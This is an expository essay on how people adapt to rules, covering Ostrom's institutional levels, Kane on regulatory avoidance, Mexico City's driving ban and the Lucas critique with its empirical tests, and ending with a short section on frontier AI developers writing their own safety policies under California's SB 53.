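# Strategic adaptation and the limits of designed rules, from economic policy to AI governance

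## How rules meet people who respond to them

Strategic adaptation is a change in behaviour that people or organisations make in response to a rule, in pursuit of their own goals. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars study it because it helps to explain why rules often work at first and then work less well without being changed. For example, the American outdoor-clothing company L.L.Bean used to let customers return products even decades after buying them, and the guarantee was a selling point. The company ended it in February 2018. NPR (2018) reported that a small but growing number of customers had come to treat the guarantee as a lifetime replacement programme, and that some sought refunds for things they had picked up at yard sales. According to Fortune (2018), L.L.Bean said that about 15% of recent returns were bogus and had cost it $250 million. The company was defending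 an unpopular decision when it gave these figures, and a year earlier its own spokesperson had said that customers took advantage of the policy less than one might expect. Still, some customers had changed how they used the guarantee while its wording stayed the same.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, and her husband and collaborator Vincent Ostrom. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) quotes her very broad definition of an institution, which covers all the prescriptions people use to organise their repeated dealings with one another. For asking why rules fail, it is more useful to define an institution slightly more narrowly, as a set of rules, with ways of monitoring and enforcing them, that structures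 how people deal with one another. A participant is any person, firm or AI system whose behaviour the rule's makers want to shape.

The rule in use, which is the one people follow and enforce, can differ a good deal from the rule on paper. Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, identifies rules in use as those participants would cite if they had to justify their actions to each other. Researchers cannot find these rules just by sending out a questionnaire, because many are unwritten and participants may not think of them as rules. Ostrom advises researchers to spend time at the site and learn which questions to ask.

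According to the legal scholar Daniel Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, Ostrom's work left mostly open how the two kinds of rule relate. Cole describes a range from cases where people more or less follow the law on the books to cases where it has no visible connection with what they do. In between, people follow the law as social norms have modified it.

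L.L.Bean's guarantee, though not a law, worked like Cole's in-between cases. The text set no time limit. The guarantee stayed affordable because of a norm that customers return boots only when the boots have failed, and the company's spokesperson said it relied on "the goodwill of our customers". A reporter who brought in four-year-old shoes with broken stitching got a new pair without having to prove when he had bought them. Once enough customers dropped the norm, the guarantee became a different rule in practice.

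Enforcement is also part of what defines a rule. Authorities fall far short of fully enforcing most rules, and Cole concedes that nobody can say objectively how little enforcement is too little for something to count as a rule.

### Three levels of rules

Ostrom sorts decisions about rules into three levels. Among farmers who share an irrigation canal, operational decisions are the daily ones that rules govern directly, such as how much water a farmer draws and whether she clears her stretch of the channel. Setting the rotation and the fines, perhaps at a meeting of the irrigators' association, is collective choice. Constitutional decisions determine who may join the association and how it votes.

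Levels of rule-making nest inside larger ones. *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, a teaching paper in the Ostroms' tradition, gives the example of a public corporation in the United States. The corporation makes rules for its staff, but it takes its own form from corporate and tax law, which legislators wrote under the constraints of the Constitution. The Ostroms were also interested in systems where several partly independent authorities make rules side by side, which they called polycentric governance.

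People move between levels all the time, often without noticing. Ostrom points out that when a boss asks an employee how they might change the way they do something, the two have stopped acting within the rules and started making them. McGinnis describes a deliberate version, the "level-shifting strategy", in which participants who feel poorly served in one forum try to move the question to another.

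Cole follows Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, through all three levels. The Eighteenth Amendment, a constitutional rule, outlawed making, transporting and selling alcohol from 1920, though not drinking it. Congress added details and exemptions in the Volstead Act. At the operational level, most people complied at first. Then black markets appeared, organised crime profited from them, and consumption rose back towards its old level. The public turned against Prohibition. Congress proposed a repeal in February 1933, and three-quarters of the states ratified it that year.

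Explaining the end of Prohibition requires studying both the drinkers and bootleggers, whose behaviour helps explain why it ended, and Congress, whose decisions help explain how. *A Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems* (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) makes a similar point about natural resources. According to the paper, most studies either took the operational rules as fixed and asked how users would behave, or examined how groups choose policies and left out the users. It argues that judging whether an arrangement will last requires analysing the two together.

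### Four ways a working rule can fail

A rule that has been doing its job can stop doing it in at least four ways:

- Participants comply with its letter and defeat its purpose. An American depositor with more money than federal insurance covers can use a clearing service that spreads it over many banks, so that every slice falls under the limit.
- Participants leave its reach. Large American banks use foreign subsidiaries for business that US rules forbid or supervise more closely.
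- Participants get the rule changed. Financial firms lobby politicians and regulators to soften rules that have begun to cost them money.
- The environment changes around it. An irrigation agency with a fixed maintenance budget cannot repair the canal after a major flood.

The canal example is Ostrom's. The banking cases come from Kane (2012), *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, a polemical paper by an economist who had written about financial regulation for decades. Kane distinguishes avoidance, which obeys the words of a rule but frustrates its intent, from evasion, which is plain disobedience, like the bootleggers'. A government with enough police and heavy enough fines can often reduce evasion. Avoidance is harder to deal with because the avoider has broken no rule. Kane adds that regulators are reluctant to roll back a dodge once it is widely used. The deposit-splitting service had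 over 3,000 member institutions when he wrote.

Strategic adaptation covers the first three failures, but not environmental change. A rough test for environmental change is whether the rule would still have failed if every participant had behaved exactly as they did before it existed. A flood is a clear case. New technology can be harder to classify. Ostrom notes that new technology and new circumstances change the events to which a rule's words apply, even if everyone agreed at the start on what the words meant. But a new technology may also give participants a way round the rule that they lacked before.

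Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, argued that rising inflation and technical change in the 1960s and 1970s made old banking rules obsolete. He argued that the same changes also led banks to respond faster and regulators to respond more slowly, until innovation could overwhelm the traditional forms of regulation.

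Rule-makers would like their rules to be robust, meaning that they keep performing despite shocks or changes in behaviour. But Anderies and colleagues observe that a robust system will typically perform less efficiently than a fragile one in normal conditions, and that its advantage appears only when something goes wrong.

### The thesis as premises

The economist Arnold Kling argues in his essay *Systems Get Gamed* (2026) that "systems decay as people learn to game those systems," and he applies the claim to every business, religion, political system and set of social norms. In his account, an institution survives if it adapts and renews itself so that its incentives deter the worst of the gaming, and decays otherwise.

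Kling's support for this is partly memory and partly economists' folklore. Senior managers at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, where he once worked, kept tinkering with the bonus scheme, and he thinks they had to, since keeping one scheme for many years is like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. The folklore concerns a nail factory under central planning. Planners who count nails get a lot of tiny ones, and planners who weigh them get a single gigantic nail. (The general form of that story is Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target.)

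The examples are plausible, but nobody could test the thesis as Kling puts it. If an institution declines, people must have gamed it; if it lasts, it must have renewed itself in time. Evidence gets a grip only on the separate claims that the argument needs:

1. The rule's makers fitted it to how participants behaved under earlier conditions.
2. Participants' goals differ from the rule's purpose.
3. Participants have room to respond.
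4. Their response lowers the rule's value.
5. The rule's makers revise it more slowly than participants respond.

Any of these claims can be false in a given case. The economist Robert Lucas made the claim about earlier conditions famous in his critique of policy forecasting, but a rule-maker may have anticipated the response and allowed for it. Goals sometimes converge. Kane compares regulation to bringing up a child, and says that enforcement problems disappear once the child takes pride in following the parents' rules. Some responses are also harmless or even helpful.

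Mexico City's driving ban is a good case for applying the list. In November 1989 the authorities barred nearly every private car from the roads on one weekday a week, set by the last digit of its licence plate. Fines were heavy, violations were easy to spot, and nearly everyone complied. *The Effect of Transport Policies on Car Use* (Gallego, Montero and Salas, 2013) uses carbon monoxide levels to gauge traffic, since almost all of the gas came from vehicles. Carbon monoxide at the morning peak fell by 13% in the first month, but after about a year it had settled at 11% above its level before the ban.

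Gallego and colleagues favour the explanation that some households bought another car whose number plate ended in a different digit. This would be textbook avoidance, because every car still stays at home on its assigned day. Some of the evidence fits. At weekends, when the ban did not apply, carbon monoxide did not fall at first and later rose by about 20%, as it would if there were more cars. The swing was also largest in middle-income districts. Rich households already had spare cars and poor ones could not afford a second, so only middle-income households had both a reason and the means to buy one.

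On this reading, all five claims hold. The ban would have cut traffic if households had kept the cars they had. But they wanted to go on driving, and they could get around the ban by buying another car. The extra cars more than cancelled the benefit. The programme did not change in any relevant way for two years, while households needed only about one to adjust.

The evidence that drivers bought second cars to get around the ban is weaker than the story's fame suggests. *Who drives, where, and when* (Guerra and Reyes, 2021) reviewed 235 papers mentioning licence-plate restrictions and found only nine that tested this explanation directly, none of which produced strong results. Many of the others repeated it as established fact. Drivers have cheaper options than buying a second car, such as moving a trip to another day or avoiding heavily policed streets. Wealthier households in Mexico City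 now often buy a newer car that is exempt from the restriction, and about two-thirds of the vehicles on the road on weekdays and Saturdays are exempt. Researchers even disagree about whether the ban worked at first, since an earlier study by the economist Lucas Davis found no fall in pollution right after it began. There is decent evidence that the ban did not produce a lasting cut in traffic, but much less for any single account of how drivers undid it.

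It also gives no reason to expect the same result everywhere. In Gallego and colleagues' model, a driving ban can keep working, or even work better over time, if cars are expensive enough. Beijing has a similar ban, but residents must win a lottery with long odds before they can buy a car, so they are far less able to adapt to the ban.

The claim about speed has the weakest support of the five so far. Kane (2012) says that avoidance happens rapidly while new regulation usually takes considerable time. But in his 1981 paper, Kane used the banks' quicker adaptation as a hypothesis to explain events and did not measure it separately. Speed also depends on who controls the rule. L.L.Bean set its own policy and announced the new one in a single letter to customers.

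### Frontier developers and their own rules

The same question of ownership comes up with AI. Lawmakers need a measurable test for which companies count as frontier developers, those that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, defines them as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The legislature evidently expected these definitions to become outdated, since it requires a state department to recommend whether to update them by January 2027 and every year after that.

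A frontier safety policy is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It can resemble regulation, with thresholds and required safeguards, but the company writes it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the third in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the third version. In Ostrom's terms, such a company occupies two levels at once, because its staff work under the policy and its leadership decides what the policy says. It can therefore revise its rule much faster than a legislature could, for good reasons or bad ones.

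SB 53 takes away only some of that freedom, because developers still write their own safety rules. The law requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and provides for civil penalties. Anthropic keeps a separate document for this, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its older policy as its view of best practice, even where that differs from what regulators require. A large developer can still change its statutory framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

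## The Lucas critique, step by step

The Lucas critique is the argument that relationships observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy. It makes the claim that rule-makers fit their rules to how people behaved under earlier conditions precise enough to calculate with. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the statistical models his colleagues used to forecast the economy, including some that forecast it very well, could not predict the effects of a change in government policy.

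### The models Lucas attacked

By the early 1970s, economists had a standard method for advising on policy. They fitted equations to past data on spending, investment, wages and prices, then used them to simulate the effects of a hypothetical path for taxes or the money supply. Confidence in this method had been high. Lucas and Thomas Sargent recalled in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978) that Keynesian policy-making in the 1960s had seemed about as free of ideological trouble as applied chemistry.

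The most disputed product of these models was a long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a curve, fitted to British data from 1861 to 1913, in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew an American version with prices in place of wages and called it a "menu of choice". *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) shows that they described the curve as a set of guesses and warned that policy in the next few years might itself shift it. Textbook histories often say instead that they promised a stable menu.

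Simulations with the big forecasting models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that this was impossible, because once workers and firms came to expect the higher inflation, unemployment would return to its original level. Economists ran their models to test that claim, and according to Lucas the simulations contradicted it every time. He argued that the simulations could not test the claim, because they held fixed the behaviour that Friedman and Phelps expected to change.

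Lucas's objection would apply even if economists had made no measurement errors and their model described the economy perfectly up to the day the policy changed.

### Two equations

Lucas wrote the standard approach as a single equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Y(t+1) = F(Y(t), X(t), θ, u)

Y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as output, prices and employment. X(t) is the set of policy variables, such as tax rates, and u is random shocks. θ (theta) is a list of numbers that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. The economist picks a form for the function F, estimates θ from past data, and then tries out different paths for X. Comparing policies this way is valid only if θ stays the same whichever path the government chooses.

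But θ sums up the decisions of people who look ahead. How much a household spends out of a pay rise depends on whether it expects the rise to last, and whether a firm buys a machine this year depends on what it expects to happen to taxes next year. These expectations depend on how policymakers usually act. Holding θ fixed while changing the policy therefore means assuming that people won't adjust their expectations to the new policy.

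Lucas therefore added an equation for policy:

X(t) = G(Y(t), λ, v)

Policy is now a rule that sets the policy variables, X, according to the state of the economy. λ (lambda) stands for the rule's settings, such as how far taxes fall in a recession, and v stands for random departures from the rule. The equation for the economy becomes Y(t+1) = F(Y(t), X(t), θ(λ), u). A change in λ alters the path of X, which the old simulations captured, but it also alters θ, which they held fixed. The economist must then estimate how θ varies with λ, which is harder than estimating a single value of θ.

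Economists call a relationship structural if it stays the same when policy changes. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, traces the idea to the Cowles Commission, a research group that did much to found modern econometrics. Lucas claimed little originality. He wrote that nearly everything in his critique was already implicit in work by Frank Knight, Friedman and John Muth. He also credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating most of his criticisms, although Tinbergen had given the standard approach its classic form.

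Lucas took the idea of rational expectations from Muth. It means that people act on the true probabilities. They still make mistakes, but not in a pattern they could have spotted and corrected.

### A household that cannot tell a raise from a windfall

Lucas's easiest example concerns consumption. The numbers in this illustration are invented, but the formula is his.

A household's income has a lasting part and a temporary part, but the household sees only the total. It wants to spend 90% of the lasting part. One year its income is $100 higher than expected, and it has to guess how much of the increase will last. Suppose that in its experience the lasting part has a variance of 4 and the temporary part a variance of 1. Then its best guess is that 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the $100 will last, so it spends an extra 0.9 × $80 = $72.

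An economist who studies this household will find that it spends 72 cents of each unexpected extra dollar. The finding is correct, and forecasts based on it will work well as long as the household's income follows the same pattern as before.

Now the government starts handing out rebates and imposing surcharges at irregular times. They average zero and are unrelated to the rest of the household's income, but they raise the variance of the temporary part from 1 to 4. Once the household knows this, it treats only 4/(4 + 4), or half, of any surprise as lasting. It spends 0.9 × $50 = $45 of an unexpected $100.

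| | Before the policy | After it, forecast from old data | After it, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of temporary income | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Spent from each unexpected dollar | $0.72 | $0.72 | $0.45 |
| Variance of spending | 2.59 | 4.15 | 1.62 |

The forecast for a single surprise is 60% too high. The old equation also predicts that the variance of spending will rise when income becomes more erratic, but it falls, because the household has learned to ignore more of the changes in its income. In Lucas's version of the example, the old equation gets average spending right but the variance wrong, and the error does not fade with time.

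The economist measured 0.72 accurately, and the household budgeted sensibly throughout. But only the 0.9 was structural, because it reflects what the household wants. The 0.72 also depended on how the household's income used to vary. An economist who knew the 0.9, the variances and the plan for rebates could have calculated the 0.45 before the first rebate went out. Lucas thought this kind of forecasting was harder than the usual kind but feasible.

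The forecast error also depends on the form of the policy. If the government promises the household a permanent fixed supplement, the household should immediately raise its spending by 0.9 of the supplement. In Lucas's fuller model, the old equation estimates lasting income from a weighted average of past incomes, so it predicts that spending will rise gradually over several years. That forecast is too low at first but eventually becomes accurate. If the supplement grows at a steady rate, the forecast may never become accurate.

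### The same arithmetic for inflation

Lucas's treatment of inflation works like the household example, with sellers in place of the household. The sellers trade in many separate markets. Each sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. A higher price may mean that demand for the seller's goods has gone up, in which case it pays to produce more, or it may mean that all prices are rising, in which case it doesn't. Sellers weigh the two possibilities by past experience. When Lucas averages over all the markets, he gets a relationship that amounts to this:

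output above trend = w × β × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here β is how strongly sellers respond when they believe their own price has risen relative to others, and w is the share of price variance that has been specific to individual markets.

While average inflation stays at, say, 2%, expected inflation barely moves, and in the data each extra point of inflation reliably appears to raise output by a fixed amount. If the government acts on this and raises inflation to 5% for good, sellers come to expect 5%, the bracket returns to zero, and output returns to its trend. If inflation also becomes more erratic, w falls, and even surprise inflation raises output by less than before. Lucas remarked that the existing equations had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the worsening of the trade-off that followed.

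In *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), the economist David Glasner objects that Lucas draws a general conclusion from an example that rules out every way an economy can go wrong except a misreading of the general price level. Glasner compares this to drawing an equilateral triangle and concluding that all triangles have equal sides. This is a good objection to the claim that no lasting trade-off can exist, but a weaker one to the claim that a stable trade-off in past data may disappear once a government tries to use it. A single coherent example is enough to show that such a disappearance is possible.

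John Cochrane (2023), an economist who admires Lucas's work, writes that Lucas's way of doing macroeconomics has lasted, but his prediction that money affects the real economy only when its growth is unexpected did not hold up.

Keynesian economists at the time doubted that the critique mattered much in practice. They argued that the parameters of their models had stayed stable through the 1970s, and that adding supply shocks was a simpler way to explain why inflation and unemployment had risen together, according to a history of their replies by Goutsmedt, Sergi and colleagues. That explanation blamed a change in the environment rather than a response to policy. The two can be hard to tell apart, and statistical tests for the critique have produced conflicting results. Lucas allowed that some of the drift in θ had other causes, such as new technology.

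### Why good forecasts do not settle the matter

The standard approach assumes that θ never changes. If that is true, accurate short-run forecasts are a sign that the economist has found the right θ, and the same θ can be used to evaluate every policy. A good forecasting record is then a reason to trust the model on policy.

Lucas noticed that professional forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. If it were, older data would always help, and data from extreme periods would help most. Yet forecasters rarely used the figures for 1929 to 1946, which were easy to get and covered both the Depression and the war. They also kept re-estimating their equations. If an equation had been running too high for several quarters, they lowered its predictions by the average error. The Wharton group's forecasts, which included adjustments of this kind, were more accurate than those its published model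 produced without them.

Lucas had no quarrel with any of this as forecasting. He thought that forecasters were in effect using a different model, one that Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed, in which θ wanders at random:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ξ(t+1)

where ξ is a fresh random step each period. Someone who keeps re-estimating θ can forecast the next quarter well, because θ has hardly moved since the last estimate. But the steps add up. The variance of the total movement over n periods is n times the variance of one step, so it grows without limit as the economist looks further ahead. A forecaster can therefore have small errors every quarter and still know next to nothing about the long run.

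An economist who re-estimated the household's spending every year would see the estimate fall from 72 cents to 45 and would forecast fairly well, except around the change. But a finance minister wants to know what the rebates will do before they start, when all the data come from the old policy. More of the same data would not help. As Vansteenberghe explains, Sargent showed in 1976 that two models can fit the data equally well under the current policy and differ only in which one still holds after the policy changes.

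### When the premises fail

Lucas summed up his essay in one syllogism. The equations in a model consist of people's optimal decisions, and those decisions change when the conditions people face change, so a change in policy will change the equations. The argument applies to a real change in policy only if people know about it and expect it to last.

Few households know the variances they would need to make an optimal decision, so the assumption that they decide optimally is doubtful. If a household follows a rule of thumb and spends 72 cents of every surprise dollar whatever the government does, the old forecast stays correct and the critique has no force. But if a few unexpected surcharges make the household more careful, it will spend less than 72 cents, though perhaps not exactly 45. The old forecast is then still wrong, and the economist can no longer calculate the right one. Limited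 rationality therefore weakens Lucas's hope of calculating θ(λ) more than it weakens his warning against treating θ as fixed.

Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, illustrated the same point with an example from American football. He imagined someone predicting what the Houston team would do on fourth down, its last attempt to gain the required ground, when it was deep in its own half. Houston had always punted the ball away, so one could predict another punt without understanding the game. But if the league changed the rules to allow, say, six attempts instead of four, a punt on the fourth would make little sense. Sargent argued that extrapolation tends to fail in exactly the cases where a prediction would be most interesting. It can fail this way even if Houston's coach is not a perfect strategist, as long as he takes the new rule into account.

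Slow learning is a more serious difficulty. If people take years to notice a new policy, the old θ may remain accurate for years. Franklin Fisher, an economist whom Lucas quotes, described this as fooling all of the people some of the time. Lucas agreed that this could happen but denied that it justified the usual method. Some policies change behaviour at once. If the government announces a temporary tax surcharge, households will dip into savings to keep up their spending, and the share of take-home income they spend will jump immediately. When behaviour changes slowly, policymakers still need to consider the eventual cost. Lucas also thought the effects of unannounced policy changes were the hardest to forecast, because people discover the changes gradually, at first perhaps only as extra noise.

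Slow learning also doesn't always end where Lucas's calculations would put it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sargent, Thomas*, Albert Marcet and Sargent showed in 1989 that people who learn from data as a statistician would can arrive at rational expectations only under certain conditions. Sargent later drew attention to economies that occasionally break far away from equilibrium.

Economists still have some idea of when they can safely use past data. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, distinguish policy that surprises people each period from policy announced in advance. Treating policy as a series of surprises is reasonable for modest changes over short periods, but if the changes were large or repeated, people would eventually notice that the surprises all went in the same direction. When Kitagawa and Martinalli calculated the interest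 rates that the Federal Reserve should have set over the eight quarters from the start of 2006, the surprises needed were large for several quarters in a row, which they concede makes the result less believable.

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) go further and prove that past data can in principle yield forecasts that are not subject to the critique, provided that the economist has measured how people responded both to sudden changes in policy and to news about future policy. By combining these responses, the economist can reproduce the path of policy that people would expect under the new rule. The proof assumes that effects are proportional to their causes and that people respond only to the expected path of policy, not to the rule behind it. The second assumption excludes cases where people have to work out what a signal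 means, as Lucas's sellers do, and as the household does when it asks how much of its extra income will last. They add that their method is better suited to comparing ways of smoothing the business cycle than to studying a change in the inflation target. It is therefore poorly suited to the original dispute over permanently higher inflation.

The old θ can also persist when people don't believe a new policy will last. A household that hears about the rebate scheme and expects the government to drop it within a month has no reason to change its habits. Lucas's example of an investment tax credit, which reduces a firm's tax bill when it buys equipment, shows how much the expected duration of a policy can matter. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms expected every tax change to be permanent. Lucas imagined a credit that is typically off for five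 years and then on for one. Firms that know the pattern will rush to buy while the credit lasts. Using Hall and Jorgenson's figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, Lucas found that switching the credit on would add about 4.5 times as much capital as their method implied. He expected a more realistic model, with delays in investment, to lower that figure somewhat.

This also exposes a weakness in the idea of a clean switch from one policy to another. Lucas's calculation already assumes that firms under the on-and-off credit expect it to come and go. In *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, Chemla and Hennessy extend this point to economists' models in general. The people in these models usually regard a policy change as impossible or are taken completely by surprise when it happens. Real people know that policy may change, and that economists' estimates help guide the change, so their behaviour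 under the old policy already reflects some expectation of a new one. Estimates that ignore this can be too high or too low, or even have the wrong sign.

### What carries over to other rules

Lucas's warning also applies outside macroeconomics. When people's choices depend on what they expect a rule to do, their behaviour under one rule is weak evidence of how they would behave under another. An official who expected Mexico City's driving ban to cut weekday driving by a fifth would have been treating θ as fixed, where θ is how many cars people own and when they use them.

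The critique also applies to people who are not trying to defeat a rule. Lucas's household responds to the rebates just as it would if its employer had made its pay more erratic. This is strategic adaptation only in a mild sense, and a rule-maker who looks only for cheats would miss it.

However, the two equations imply only that forecasts based on old behaviour go wrong, not that rules decay. The error can run in either direction. For example, the tax credit worked better than the standard forecast because firms understood it. Kling's thesis also needs evidence that responses are harmful and that they come faster than rules are revised, and the Lucas critique provides neither. Goodhart's law is closer to what he has in mind.

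Lucas's calculations are also harder to apply elsewhere than his warning. He could work out θ(λ) because he assumed a simple rule that everyone understood and a long record of the same kind of event. He doubted that anyone could do the same for the actual tax credit of 1962, because it was new and firms had no pattern to go by. Most new laws present the same problem. Even in economics, where the data are unusually good, Heckman judged in 1999 that researchers had found few stable structural parameters.

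In Lucas's equations, the government sets λ, and each household is too small to influence that choice. The equations cannot represent a bank that lobbies to soften a rule or an AI company that writes its own safety policy. In Ostrom's terms, the people in Lucas's model act only at the operational level.

Lucas wrote that policy-makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence", and he noted with approval that this suited democratic government. His advice depends on citizens not using what they learn to defeat the policy. Telling a household how the rebates work makes its response easier to predict, and the government loses nothing by doing so. If a tax office published its list of next year's audits, taxpayers would also become more predictable, but mostly because the dishonest ones would know when they could safely cheat.

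## What economic data say about the size of the effect

Lucas showed that the numbers describing people's behaviour can change when policy changes, but not how much they change in practice. If the rebate scheme had cut the household's spending from 72 cents of each unexpected dollar to 71, a finance minister could ignore the change. Economists have since tried to measure the effect, mostly with data on inflation, output and interest rates, but they disagree about its size.

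### Looking for breaks

Economists can check whether an equation describing people's behaviour changed when policy did. The standard tool is the Chow test, which fits the equation once to the whole period, then separately to the years before and after the policy change. Two separate equations always fit at least as well as one, so economists conclude that the relationship changed only if the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

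A test of "super exogeneity" applies this idea to two equations, one for policy and one for behaviour. The economist first confirms that the policy equation changed, then checks whether the behavioural equation changed too. If only the policy equation changed, the critique seems not to apply to the behavioural equation.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's essay and classified the evidence each one gave. They found almost no empirical support for the critique. They also ran a super-exogeneity test on British money demand (how much money people choose to hold) and concluded that the critique did not hold there. They reported that many other studies had refuted it for other relationships.

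That result is informative only if the tests could have found the effect. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with a simulated economy built so that the critique mattered. He found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. Macroeconomists rarely have large samples, so their failure to find a break is weak evidence that there was none.

### How far the equations should have moved

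Several studies have found that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed how it set interest rates around 1980. By one estimate, it raised rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. If Lucas was right, simple equations that forecast output and inflation from past values should have broken down after this change, yet they often appeared fairly stable. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) examined this puzzle.

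Rudebusch asked how large a break one should expect. He wrote down an economy of forward-looking people, varied how much their expectations mattered, and worked out what equation for output an economist would find under three different policies. One number in that equation is the share of a boom or slump that carries over into the next period:

| Weight on expectations | Weak response to inflation and output | Strong response to inflation only | Strong response to both |
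|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Modest | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Strong | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Extreme | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

A weak response here means raising interest rates by 1.1 points for each extra point of inflation and 0.5 points for each extra point of output. A strong response means raising them by 2.5 and 1.0 points. Rudebusch considered the extreme version implausible. In the other versions, the number fell by at most 0.08.

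The effect of past inflation on output was less steady. With a strong weight on expectations, it went from zero to −0.16 when the central bank became tougher on inflation. The change would have been smaller, at 0.10, if expectations played no role.

Rudebusch then simulated the historical shifts in policy. For each combination of model and policies, he generated 5,000 artificial histories of 240 quarters, with the policy changing halfway through. The people in the model recognised the new policy at once and fully believed in it, which made the change easy to detect. He set the Chow test to give a false alarm in 5% of histories. In the forward-looking economies, it typically reported a break in about 6%, and never in more than 15.8%. The equations he fitted under each policy were also similar on average, so a weak test was not the main reason for finding so few breaks.

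Such a result can arise because policy changed little or because behaviour responds weakly to policy. Rudebusch put most weight on the weak response, because nearly every study of the Federal Reserve had found a substantial change in policy. The response was weak partly because interest rates had little effect on output in his model. When he roughly doubled that effect, the test found a break in up to 45% of histories. He also warned that an equation that had held up through past shifts might not be suitable for analysing a policy outside historical experience.

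### A noisier decade and a bigger shift

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that earlier researchers had missed the effect because they used the Chow test, which assumes that the random errors around an equation are equally large before and after a policy change. A change in policy can alter the size of those errors as well as the equation itself, and American output and inflation both became much steadier in the 1980s. When errors are larger in one period than the other, the test can fail to detect a real shift in the equation.

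To find out how much this mattered, Lubik and Surico simulated 20,000 histories, each with a change in policy and about as many quarters of data as economists usually have. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the ordinary test found a break in the inflation equation in 9% of histories and in the output equation in only 3%, which is no better than chance. A version that corrected for the change in noise found breaks in 45% and 17% of histories, respectively.

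The ordinary test found the break in the policy equation 91% of the time. An economist who ran a super-exogeneity test on these histories would therefore usually conclude that policy had changed and behaviour had not, even though Lubik and Surico had built the critique into the economy. Ericsson and Irons had treated this pattern as a refutation of the critique.

In actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the ordinary test again found no break in output or inflation. Tests that allowed for changing noise found a break in inflation in 1981 and one in output in 1983. The policy equation had a break in 1980, soon after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve and shifted its policy sharply toward fighting inflation.

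Lubik and Surico also disagreed with Rudebusch about which policy shift to simulate. If a central bank raises interest rates by less than a point for each extra point of inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises. In their model, many different paths for the economy are then consistent with rational expectations, and the economy is more volatile. Estimates put the Federal Reserve's response below one point before 1979, but Rudebusch raised the early figures to 1.1 because his method needed a stable economy. Lubik and Surico simulated an increase in the response from 0.4 to 1.5 points. When they tried an increase from 1.5 to 2.5, even the corrected test found the break in inflation in only 23% of simulated histories.

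Lubik and Surico's choices are also open to question. Their figure of 0.4 is well below the estimates of 0.81 and 0.86 that Rudebusch had adjusted, and the people in their model care only about the future, which goes beyond even the version he thought extreme. The breaks in the actual data don't depend on those choices, but their timing alone doesn't show that policy caused them. The economy may simply have suffered smaller shocks after the early 1980s. Lubik and Surico reply that in their model smaller shocks make inflation less volatile but no less persistent, whereas the change in policy cuts its persistence by 58%. Actual inflation also became less persistent, which favours policy as the explanation, though they concede that their results depend on the model.

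### Models built to survive a change in policy

Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy does not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested whether such models were more stable. They compared three small models of the US economy, using quarterly data from 1966 to 1997. A backward-looking model forecast inflation and output from past values. The other two assumed that households and firms optimise and have rational expectations, and one of these also let shocks persist from quarter to quarter. Estrella and Fuhrer let policy change at dates such as October 1979, when Volcker's Federal Reserve changed its methods, and tested whether the other equations stayed the same.

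The backward-looking model passed the stability test. If nothing had changed, chance alone would have produced differences as large as those observed at least 19% of the time. The optimising model with persistent shocks failed at the usual 5% level for every choice of dates, and the simpler optimising model failed by a wide margin. The simpler model had also fitted badly from the start. After 1979, the correlation between its predicted inflation and actual inflation was −0.90, compared with 0.93 for the backward-looking model.

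The backward-looking model's advantage was smaller than it first appears. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of fixing it beforehand, that model also failed, though by a much smaller margin. The simpler optimising model failed because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted. Estrella and Fuhrer found no clear change in how its variables responded to one another, but the model fitted so poorly that such a change would have been hard to detect.

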